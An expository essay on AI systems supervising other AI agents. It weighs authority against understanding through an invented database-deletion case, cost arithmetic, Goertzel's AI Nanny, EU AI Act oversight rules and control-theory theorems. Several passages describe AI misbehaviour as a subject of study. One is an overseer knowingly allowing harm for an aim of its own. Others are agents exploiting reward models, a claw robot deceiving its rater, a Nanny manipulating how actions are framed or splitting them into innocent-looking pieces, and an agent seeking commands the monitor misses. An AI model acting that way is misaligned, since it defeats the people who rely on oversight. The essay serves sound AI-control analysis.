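# Can an AI system that does not understand its world be trusted to supervise other AI systems?

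## What an AI overseer does, and what it means to understand its world

In AI oversight by AI, one AI system, the overseer, watches, judges or directs the work of another, the agent. The agent acts on the world through tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. Most agents today, and many overseers, run on large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to follow instructions.

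Companies use AI overseers because an agent can issue commands faster than any person can read them, and a person who must approve hundreds a day soon approves them out of habit. An AI overseer is quick and does not tire, but it may not be able to tell what the commands will do, and it may understand the situation less well than the agent it supervises.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its database. The agent adds tables, moves data and deletes what nobody uses any more. Before each command runs, a second AI system, the overseer, decides whether to allow or block it.

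### The powers of an overseer

Supervisory authority is the set of powers that an overseer holds over an agent. These powers vary in reach, and the database overseer's power to block is somewhere in the middle. An overseer may be able to do the following, in order of reach.

- Observe. The overseer reads the agent's commands and outputs, perhaps also its written reasoning, and keeps a record. Nothing in the database changes as a result.
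- Flag. The overseer alerts a person, or another system, to a command that looks wrong. The command may already have run by then.
- Block. The overseer stops a command before it takes effect. Its errors now land directly on the company. A miss is a harmful action that the overseer lets through; a false block is a harmless action that it stops.
- Direct. The overseer tells the agent what to do next, for instance to copy a table before deleting it. A mistaken instruction becomes a mistaken action.
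- Reward or train. The overseer scores the agent's work, and a training process uses the scores to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. One wrong score does little. A habit of wrong scores, such as high marks for every clean-up that frees disk space, changes what the agent does later in databases that the overseer will never see.
- Appoint a successor. The overseer picks the system that will replace the agent, or the one that will take over its own post. A bad choice outlasts the overseer that made it.

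The order follows how far an error can spread before someone else can correct it, which is the main reason to ask for more understanding from an overseer with more power. The order is only rough, since blocking every command from a payments agent for a day could easily do more damage than one bad instruction.

An overseer also loses a power if it is too slow to use it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that, for any action that bears on safety, the oversight pipeline detect and intervene faster than the AI system acts. Where it cannot, the deployment must detect the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the checks catch up. If harm has occurred during the gap, the operators must halt the agent, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm and change the design before a restart. For example, if the database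 overseer needs four seconds to reach a verdict and the agent issues ten commands a second, the overseer can block commands only when they are held until it decides.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes two jobs that the everyday word "oversight" covers, control and oversight in a narrower sense. The paper is about people who supervise AI systems, but the distinction also applies to AI supervisors. It defines control as operational work, done before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them and gives people reasons to avoid the next one. The management literature that the paper starts from describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and overseeing as watching what others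 do without doing it oneself.

Oversight has to be combined with control when people expect it to prevent something. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, anomaly detection, software monitors a system and nobody pays attention until an alarm goes off, when a person steps in. That intervention is control, and without it the alarm prevents nothing. Of the six powers, observing and flagging are oversight, while blocking and directing are control. Training seems to be control too, since Manheim and Homewood count training on human feedback as control that takes place before deployment. Appointing a successor is harder to classify, but it looks most like a governance decision, which they would put under oversight. An AI overseer, in the broad sense, may do any of these things.

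Control and oversight fail under different conditions. Control that runs without a person watching needs limits defined in advance for every relevant system and every scenario where they must hold. Engineers routinely define such limits for devices like fuel injection pumps, but Manheim and Homewood think this is impossible where the context shifts or the scope of action is unbounded. Oversight after the fact works only if someone notices the failure and can undo it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers a day late, but a company needs a backup to recover data deleted the day before. A backup is one example of a fallback state, a known safe condition to which someone can return the system.

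Either way, the supervisor needs some understanding, which for Manheim and Homewood generally means knowing the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. A reviewer may overlook a failure, they say, through a simple slip or through lacking the understanding needed to recognise that type of failure. Further review helps with slips, but not with a lack of understanding that the next reviewer shares. They use software changes to show how serious this lack of understanding can be. Developers can test a change that a language model has made, or sometimes prove properties of it, but Manheim and Homewood do not regard real-time oversight of such changes in complex systems as meaningful, because very often even the people who work on the software do not know what a change will affect.

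### A table named "customers_old"

One such trap in the invented database is a table named "customers_old", which the billing system still reads every night because nobody has switched it to the new table. The agent submits a command that deletes "customers_old".

An overseer that sees only the command has little information to judge it by. The table's name suggests a leftover copy, deleting leftovers is part of the agent's job, and the command contains no error. The overseer allows the deletion, and that night the billing run fails. This miss is understandable, since most tables with such names probably are leftovers. A stricter overseer that also sees only commands could block every deletion. That would save the billing run, but it would also stop the harmless clean-up the agent is supposed to do. Designers can trade misses against false blocks, but they cannot get an overseer that sees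 only commands to distinguish an unused table from one still in use with the same sort of name.

If the overseer has the dependency records, which list the programs that read each table, it can see that the billing system reads "customers_old". It predicts that the deletion would leave the nightly run without its data, so it blocks the command. An overseer with the power to direct could instead have the agent move billing to the new table before deleting the old one.

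### Three parts of grounded understanding

The same underlying model could have produced both verdicts. The difference was its access to the facts. General ability can't make up for a lack of access, because a model couldn't learn which programs read a particular table at a particular company even from everything humans have written. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a speedometer, which shows a driver the car's speed more accurately than the feel of the road does.

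Even an overseer that received the dependency records and found billing listed there could still allow the table's deletion if it did not connect a missing table with a failed program. To make that connection, it needs a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict how its surroundings respond to actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads. In the book's weak sense of the term, a model has a world model if researchers can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the representation must also form one consistent whole, be used by the system, and support generalisation to new situations. An overseer needs something close to the strong sense, because the commands that matter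 most are often unlike the ones it has met before. How close present models come to this has to be tested by experiment.

Part of a world model can also sit outside the network. An agent can consult a map, a file of notes or a program that simulates its environment, and *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people can inspect this kind of model. The dependency records are a small example. They can be out of date, and then even an overseer with an excellent model of databases will make a wrong prediction.

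The third part of understanding is connecting words to the things they name. To judge the command, the overseer has to connect the misleading name "customers_old" with the actual table, and "delete" with an actual loss of data. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a system that has learned from text can make such connections at all.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a machine could have a meaning of their own, beyond what human readers give them. He compared the machine's position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, and they argue that a system trained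 only on the form of language cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps the cable between two islanders, learns to predict their replies and passes for one of them in small talk. When the other asks how to fend off a bear with a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with any objects. *Understanding AI* (2024), by contrast, credits language models with at least an elementary understanding because they develop world models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue more narrowly that some language models, especially those trained on human feedback, stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to refer to things in it. They explicitly make no claim that the models understand anything. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot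 open it receives feedback on its use of the word "delete". *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that such feedback weakens the premise of the octopus argument, though it reaches the model mostly as more text, and nobody seems to have tested whether it changes the model's representations.

Someone deciding whether an overseer may block commands does not need to settle this dispute. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, on Bender and Koller's definition, a translation system could build a rich, structured internal model of the world from language alone, consult it while translating, and still work without meaning. Such a system might nonetheless predict the failed billing run. And even if philosophers settled the dispute in the machines' favour, that would not show whether a particular overseer can tell that billing depends on the table.

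### A definition that a test can check

This report can therefore use a narrower working definition of grounded understanding, as the ability to predict what actions will do in the real situation, using a sound world model and access to the relevant facts. This definition includes the connection between words and things only in the practical sense that the overseer has to match names to the right objects, or its predictions will fail.

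*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a similar account for both machines and people. It holds that a system understands a property of a target to the extent that the system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links (called bridge principles) connect the model's terms to the target's, and the system can use the model to derive the property. In the invented company, the target is the software, the property is whether billing keeps running, and the links include whatever procedure keeps the dependency records consistent with the programs.

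The clause about memorising has a precise form. Let D be the data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the length in bits of the shortest description of something. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

which means that stating the hypothesis, and then whatever details it leaves open, takes fewer bits than listing the data outright. An overseer that stored every past command with its correct verdict would save nothing, since the list grows with each new case. The rule that deleting a table breaks every program that reads it is one line long and covers cases nobody has listed. Freeborn adds that compression is necessary and still not enough, because a system can compress by way of a shortcut. "Tables with 'old' in their names are safe to delete" is also one line long. It may fit the company's whole history, and it fails on the table that matters.

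Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and concerns particular properties, so an overseer might understand the database well and the payroll software hardly at all. Freeborn works with neural networks in well-defined domains such as geometry, algebra and games, and sets language models aside as a harder case. For those, one must ask both whether the model understands human language and whether this gives it any understanding of the world. Freeborn's account therefore provides a standard for understanding but no evidence that any AI overseer meets it.

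The standard can be tested. Engineers can run the deletion on a copy of the company's systems and compare the result with the overseer's prediction. Then they can change one fact, such as by moving billing to the new table, and see whether the prediction changes too. This step matters because an overseer that blocks every deletion gives the right verdict on "customers_old" without understanding anything about it.

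### Understanding and good intentions

An overseer's intentions are separate from its understanding. It has good intentions, in the loose sense that applies to a machine, if its verdicts aim at what the people who deployed it want. The overseer that saw only the command could have had entirely good intentions, and the table was still lost. A different overseer might predict the billing failure exactly and still allow the command, because its training rewarded quick approvals or because the failure would serve some aim of its own.

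These two overseers look alike in the logs, which show one "allow" and one failed billing run for each, but they need different remedies. Dependency records would correct the uninformed overseer but not the ill-intentioned one, which already knew everything it needed to. The ill-intentioned overseer would also pass a test of prediction that the uninformed one would fail.

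## The argument that authority must match understanding

The overseer that saw only the command could let a deletion through without knowing its effects. A natural response is that the company should never have given the overseer that power. The general argument runs as follows.

1. To use a power well, a system has to predict what its use of the power will do.
2. The more power a system has, the more damage its errors do.
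3. A system without understanding cannot tell when it has left the range of cases it judges well.
4. Therefore an overseer's authority should not exceed its understanding.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on delegating tasks to AI systems and people, calls for something similar, which it terms trust calibration. It holds that trust in whoever receives a task should match what the recipient can really do. Supervision is also a delegated task. The argument leaves aside conflicts of motive, which economists study as the principal-agent problem.

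### How far the premises hold

Someone has to predict the effects of using a power, but it need not be the overseer. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything, because an engineer worked out beforehand what a heater does to a room. Control theorists have proved theorems about when a regulator itself needs a model. In the invented company, an administrator could write a rule that blocks the deletion of any table that a program has read in the past month. The rule would have saved the billing run, even though it contains no world model. It relies on the administrator's understanding, and it works only while the company's software still resembles what the administrator had in mind. For most of the year, it would not protect a table that the accounts department reads annually.

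A system with more power can generally do more damage, though intelligence has little to do with this. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when a feedback loop between high-frequency trading algorithms made prices crash within minutes. The algorithms were simple by the standards of modern machine learning, but they could trade faster than people could intervene. Damage also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database, executing a trade and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. For irreversible tasks they want a steeper "authority gradient", meaning a larger difference in authority between the one who assigns the work and the one who does it.

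The same paper describes a drawback of steep gradients. The term comes from aviation, where a large gap in experience and authority can stop a junior crew member from voicing a concern. AI agents may behave similarly, since training tends to make them agreeable and inclined to follow instructions. Suppose an agent has found out that billing reads "customers_old", and an overseer with the power to direct tells it to delete the table. An agent that defers too readily will delete it without mentioning what it found. Giving the overseer more authority can therefore reduce the information it receives, which makes the error more likely as well as more harmful.

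The premise about leaving one's competence is too strong, but there is evidence for a weaker version. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, and that correcting this usually takes technical work designed for the purpose. Tallinn and Ngo describe experiments with reward models, networks that learn to imitate people's ratings of an AI system's behaviour and then score far more behaviour than people could rate. When people stopped supplying new ratings, the agents in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward models still scored highly. By then the reward models were scoring behaviour unlike anything people had rated for them, and this was not apparent from their scores.

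But a system that understands little can sometimes still detect that a situation is new to it. For example, a few lines of code could send a person every command that touches an unfamiliar kind of table. This would catch some errors, but not the one with "customers_old", because that table looks like a hundred harmless ones before it. So the premise should be that a system without understanding often won't notice when a situation is new, and that simple alarms cover only the cases that look strange.

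### What errors cost

The conclusion compares authority with understanding, and the two have no common unit. Expected cost can supply one. Suppose that one in 200 of the agent's commands would do harm, that a miss costs the company $50,000, and that a false block costs $100 in delay and staff time. Call these p, L and C. Allowing a command costs pL on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)C, so the overseer should block when

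pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

With these figures, the threshold is 100 / 50,100, or about 1 in 501. An overseer whose only information is that one in 200 commands is harmful should therefore block every command. Blocking everything costs $99.50 per command on average, while allowing everything costs $250.

Now let the overseer distinguish between commands to some extent. If it catches a share h of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless ones, its average cost per command is

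p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fC.

| Policy | Cost of misses | Cost of false blocks | Total per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $250.00 | $0 | $250.00 |
| Block everything | $0 | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| Block half of all commands at random | $125.00 | $49.75 | $174.75 |
| Catch 90% of harm, 2% false blocks | $25.00 | $1.99 | $26.99 |
| Catch 50% of harm, 2% false blocks | $125.00 | $1.99 | $126.99 |

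The overseer that catches 90% of harmful commands is easily the cheapest, even though most of its blocks are wrong. Of 10,000 commands, 50 are harmful, and it blocks 45 of them. It also blocks 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 45 of its 244 blocks, about 18%, are right. Staff who see so many wrong blocks might well ask for the overseer's removal, but removing it would be an expensive mistake.

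An overseer that cannot tell harmful commands from harmless ones blocks the same share, b, of each. Its cost is 250(1 − b) + 99.50b, which ranges from 250 if it allows everything to 99.50 if it blocks everything. It can therefore never do better than a fixed rule of blocking everything, so discretion is useful only to an overseer that can tell the two kinds of command apart.

The overseer in the last row of the table catches half the harm, so it clearly has some understanding. If the company used to allow every command, this overseer saves it $123 a command. If the company used to block every command, giving the overseer the decision loses it more than $27 a command. Whether an overseer has too much authority therefore depends on how the decision would otherwise be made. A workable reading of the argument's conclusion is that an overseer has too much authority when the company could expect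 to lose less by giving the decision to a fixed rule, a person or another system.

On this reading, the need for understanding grows with power. If a miss costs $50,000, an overseer that wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions must catch at least 61% of harmful ones to be better than blocking everything. If a miss costs $500,000, it must catch 96%, and at $5 million it must catch 99.6%. An overseer that is good enough for test databases may therefore be far from good enough for the main one.

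An overseer's ability to notice its own limits also has a dollar value. Suppose the company reorganises its software and the overseer's catch rate falls from 90% to 40%, while its false-block rate stays at 2%. The average cost per command rises to about $152. An overseer that noticed the change could switch to blocking everything, at $99.50 per command, so noticing would save about $52 per command.

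These figures are averages over many commands, so they suit a company that can absorb a loss of $50,000 but would be a poor guide for one that a single miss could ruin. They are also based on the assumption that harmful commands turn up at a steady rate. An agent that looked for harmful commands the overseer misses would lower the catch rate, and a rate measured on last year's commands would be too high.

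### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes the most sweeping form of supervisory authority, an AI system with authority over everyone that would keep the world's technology under control for up to 200 years. Its intelligence would be capped somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a very large force of robots. Its goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. At the end of the period, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

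The Nanny's purpose was to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, until people had worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel, an AI researcher, gave five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt technological progress. Second, progress lets people do ever more damage with ever less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, people will become less and less able to monitor that progress. Fourth, a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent restraint on technology would be undesirable. He acknowledged that the fifth premise was a value judgement, while the others were empirical claims.

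His case for the Nanny is better than the name suggests. He compared it to government, which he also considered offensive but necessary, and asked whether it was better than the alternatives. That is the right question on the reckoning above. The Nanny was to be significantly smarter than the people it watched, so he was not proposing to put an ignorant system in charge. He answered the worry that it might fail to recognise a technology smarter than itself by comparing it to a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. He also thought it important to get a feel for how the system behaved before giving it too much power.

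He admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, which he called "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He replied only "Oops" to the possibility that someone would find a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo. His journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

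Goertzel had offered the Nanny as an easier project than Friendly AI, a superintelligent system whose goals would reliably stay good for people. According to LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's best answer is that a Friendly AI has to preserve its goals while it rewrites itself into something massively more intelligent, and the Nanny does not rewrite itself.

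When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted the proposal on the LessWrong forum, a commenter called jimrandomh explained why this answer doesn't go far enough. The commenter argued that an AI with capped intelligence and full control over the world poses most of the same difficulties as an uncapped one. Its goals can drift even if its program never changes, because the world changes and so do the concepts the AI uses to classify it. The rule about majority opposition has large gaps. Whether people object to an action depends on how it is presented to them, which the Nanny could influence. It could also split an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces, or take actions too complex for people to follow. Even the instruction to remain open to correction is a weakness, because a system that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones.

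The objection seems right to me as a matter of design, whatever one thinks of Singularities, because the cap limits what the Nanny can understand but not its control of the world. The Nanny would still understand more than any government does, as Goertzel could reply, but courts, voters and other governments resist a government's errors. The commenter did approve of a cap for a shorter period, during development and testing, when the system would not yet be running anything. Another reply to Althaus expressed doubt that the arrangement would end on time and gave the example of Britain's income tax, which a government introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed every year since.

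### Delegates and their supervisors

Tallinn and Ngo would start by giving AI systems much less authority. They want the systems to act as delegates, which carry out tasks on request and have no lasting goals outside those tasks. A delegate can make decisions without asking at each step. But it should not do things its user hasn't asked for, even if the user would like them, or override the user's explicit instructions because it thinks it knows better. They accept that this gives up some useful autonomy.

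Limiting an agent's authority to its task also makes supervision easier. People can penalise a delegate for acting outside its task, and Tallinn and Ngo point out that this is much easier to judge than the long-term consequences of what it did. This helps an overseer with a poor grasp of the world, because it can use a list to check whether a command touches a system the agent has no reason to use, such as payroll. However, deleting "customers_old" was within the agent's task, so a scope check would not have stopped it.

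Harm of that sort requires someone to judge the work itself, and Tallinn and Ngo doubt that people can keep doing so. The more capable an AI system is, the harder it is to tell whether it is behaving as intended. Experts at chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so the person reasonably judged from the camera's view that it had grasped the ball.

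Tallinn and Ngo see two ways AI can help with supervision. People can use it as a tool, such as a reward model or a program that explains how a network reached its decision. Or they can hand the supervision to another AI delegate, which a further delegate might supervise. Tallinn and Ngo call this recursive supervision, and they considered it speculative when they wrote. The difference matters for the matching argument because a tool adds to the understanding of a person who already has the authority, while recursive supervision moves the authority to a system whose own understanding then needs checking.

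### Cutting authority instead

If authority exceeds understanding, a company can reduce the authority. This is often easier than improving the model's understanding, which nobody knows how to do on demand, while an administrator can withdraw a permission in a minute. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what AI agents may access, notes that it is difficult to limit an agent's full range of actions and easier to limit its access to resources. It lists several ways to narrow a grant of authority. The grant can apply only under stated conditions, expire at a set time, be passed down no more than a fixed number of steps, or require approval from several parties. The database overseer, for instance, might be allowed to approve deletions only for tables less than a month old, and only until Friday.

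*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds a rule that no party can delegate more authority than it has. It represents users, agents, tools and supervisory components as points in a graph, with a line wherever one delegates to another, and applies the rule to every line. For example, an overseer could not give an agent access that the overseer itself lacked. The rule would not have helped with "customers_old", because the company had authority over the table and knowingly passed it on.

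If the overseer loses authority, someone else has to exercise it. The overseer that catches 90% of harm, for example, might only be allowed to hold a suspicious command until a person decides. If each review costs $20, the 244 held commands in every 10,000 add about 49 cents per command. A person who always decides correctly removes the false blocks, so the average total cost per command still falls slightly, from $26.99 to $25.49. But four out of five held commands are harmless, and a bored reviewer might start approving them without checking. If that reviewer releases one in five of the harmful ones, the total rises to about $70, and taking away the overseer's power to block costs the company more than leaving it in place. The change saves money only if the person misses fewer than about one in 150 of the harmful commands they review.

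### When blocking is not the safe choice

A second reply is that an overseer with little understanding can safely hold the power to block, because the worst it can do is prevent something useful. An overseer that directs has to predict the effects of an action it devises, whereas one that blocks leaves things as they are. This is roughly correct for single, separate commands.

Blocking at the slightest doubt fails when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose the agent is moving customer records to a new table and the overseer stops it after half of them. The records that billing relies on are now split between two tables. If the repair costs $5,000, then C is $5,000 for every command in the middle of the move, and the threshold for blocking rises from 1 in 501 to 1 in 11. An overseer that keeps blocking at the slightest doubt will do a lot of damage. To avoid this, it would have to know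 that a move is under way and what an interruption would leave behind, which is the kind of understanding that blocking was supposed to make unnecessary.

Engineers can remove much of this problem in advance. Databases let them group commands into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. If a transaction is interrupted, the database restores the records to their earlier state, so the overseer can safely block it partway through. But a transaction can't recall an email already sent to half the customers.

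### How boards and judges manage

People without specialist knowledge supervise specialists all the time. A company's directors could not do the chief engineer's job, and a judge in a patent case may never have studied chemistry. If authority had to match understanding of the work, neither the directors nor the judge should hold their positions.

Directors and judges can supervise people who know more than they do. Directors read accounts that independent auditors have checked, control the budget, pay for second opinions, and dismiss a chief executive whose results are bad. Judges hear experts from both sides, who have strong reason to expose each other's mistakes, and let lawyers cross-examine them. A higher court can correct the judge. Supervisors do not need to match the experts' knowledge to do any of this, but they do need to understand the evidence in front of them and the effects of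 their own decisions. Even with good auditors, directors will struggle to supervise well if they do not know what dismissing the chief executive would do to the company. The argument that authority must match understanding holds if it refers to this kind of understanding.

Some of these methods carry over to AI better than others. Results are useful where someone can check them. Tomašev and colleagues write that checking can largely replace trust for mathematical proofs and formally verified code, but not for open-ended research. In a technique called Debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Tallinn and Ngo write that Debate is limited by how easily a debater can find the flaw in a deceptive argument and how accurately the judge can assess an accusation of deceit. Rival experts in court come from different firms, but an overseer and an agent that run on the same model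 may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases, so that a second opinion adds little.

Oversight also depends on how much time the overseer has for each decision. Management scholars use "span of control" to mean the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the right number for AI to depend on the abilities of everyone involved. A board that supervises a handful of executives can take a month over a decision, but an overseer that must judge ten commands a second cannot consult experts about each one.

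### What EU law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this argument a legal requirement for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement covers the case of the half-finished move of customer records.

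*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Requiring authority goes beyond the matching argument, which only sets an upper limit on power. An overseer who sees an error also needs the right to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate.

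None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Models of system already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

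An overseer who is competent when appointed may not stay competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a commentary on these rules, argues that people keep the skill to supervise a task by doing it, and the AI system has taken that task over. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may lose the feel for what a contract has left out. The commentary cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong and they had the information to catch it. It recommends that the rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to practise regularly without it. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which is a weaker requirement than demonstrating that they can override it.

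The two articles set no standard of competence for AI overseers. Both refer to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into a system, and an AI overseer could presumably be one of them. The Act's general requirements on risk management would then cover it as a component. No other law appears to require that an AI system understand anything before it supervises another. A company that used the database overseer in a high-risk system would have to find a competent person to oversee the system, but could choose the AI overseer more or less as it liked.

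## What control theory proves about controllers and models

The engineer who designs a thermostat can do the predicting for it, so the thermostat may not need a model of its own. Some theorists have claimed that a controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, but the best-known theorem on the subject proves much less than its title suggests. A recent theorem proves more, though under assumptions that few overseers meet. If the claim were true, any overseer that did its job well would have a world model, and nobody would need to test for one.

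### The law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described regulation as a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, an online retelling of Ashby's chapter, gives this table.

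| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the regulator's goal is outcome a. It can always produce a by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It needs all three responses because no column contains the same letter twice. Without γ, it cannot produce a against disturbance 3, so at least two different outcomes will occur. If it has only one response, all three outcomes will occur.

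The general law is that the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, and *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, writes the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. K is buffering, a constant reduction that needs no action from the regulator, such as the effect of insulation on a room's temperature. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If eight faults each need a different repair (3 bits) and an overseer can only allow or block (1 bit), at least 2 bits remain, which means four different outcomes where the company wanted one.

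This law is about what a regulator can do, not what it knows, so one that picked its columns at random would have as much variety as one that always picked correctly. The law also assumes that the same response to two disturbances gives two different outcomes, which is often false for an overseer that can block commands. Blocking any of a thousand harmful deletions has the same result, since the table is still there afterwards. Two responses can therefore handle a huge variety of commands, as long as the company only wants nothing to break. They are not enough for an overseer that has to direct repairs.

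### The good regulator theorem

Fourteen years later, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to show that a regulator needs a model as well as enough responses. They considered a system with several possible states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state by a rule, which may involve chance, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. At an airport, for example, the state includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the control tower provides the responses.

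Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if it is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. It has the advantage of working for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's catch.

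The first of the proof's two steps shows that an optimal regulator, meaning one that gives outcomes the lowest possible entropy, must produce a single outcome for each state. Suppose instead that it sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could then use the response with the more common outcome more often. This would make the probabilities more unequal, which always lowers entropy. For instance, if one outcome occurs 75% of the time and another 25%, the entropy is 0.81 bits, but at 95% and 5% it is only 0.29. The original entropy was therefore not the lowest possible, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal.

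Second, the regulator might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity and keep only one response for each state. The regulator then always responds to a given state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state. They call this function a model.

The title overstates the proof in two ways. First, it refers to "every good regulator", but Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though these are all needlessly complicated. Second, most readers would expect a model to represent something about the system, but a function from states to responses need not do so. As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), such a function could assign the same action to every state.

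The overseer that blocks every command is an example. It gives the same response in every state, and the database never changes, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The overseer is therefore one of Conant and Ashby's simplest optimal regulators and, by their definition, a model of the database. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. It would be zero too if an overseer reliably let the agent wreck the database every night.

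### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He objected that an identity function, which returns the state it receives, would count as a model. He also objected that Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that receives information about disturbances but prove their theorem for one that knows the system's state perfectly, and so has nothing to work out.

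His first repair gives the regulator data from which it could deduce the state, instead of the state itself. He also changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, so that it matters whether the outcomes are good. If the data leave the state uncertain, the best response depends only on the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state given the data. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it computed these probabilities and chose its response from them. Wentworth stresses that it need not actually compute them. A table listing the right response to every possible set of data would behave identically.

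To show that a regulator must hold a model internally, he needs four conditions.

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two portions, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two sets of early data imply different probabilities for the state, at least one possible task requires different decisions.

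Under these conditions, the regulator stores information equivalent to the posterior distribution. It has to distinguish any two distributions because some task depends on the difference. It stores nothing more, because two sets of data that lead to the same distribution call for the same decisions in every task.

An overseer needs a model because it may face a range of decisions. Suppose the database overseer reads the dependency records in the morning and judges commands from memory for the rest of the day. The records leave a 10% chance that some program still needs one table, and a 30% chance for another. With the earlier costs of $50,000 for a miss and $100 for a false block, the overseer should block the deletion of either table, so it could store "block" for both and forget the percentages. But if some false blocks cost $12,500, the threshold for blocking those commands is 20%, and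 the overseer has to remember which table is which.

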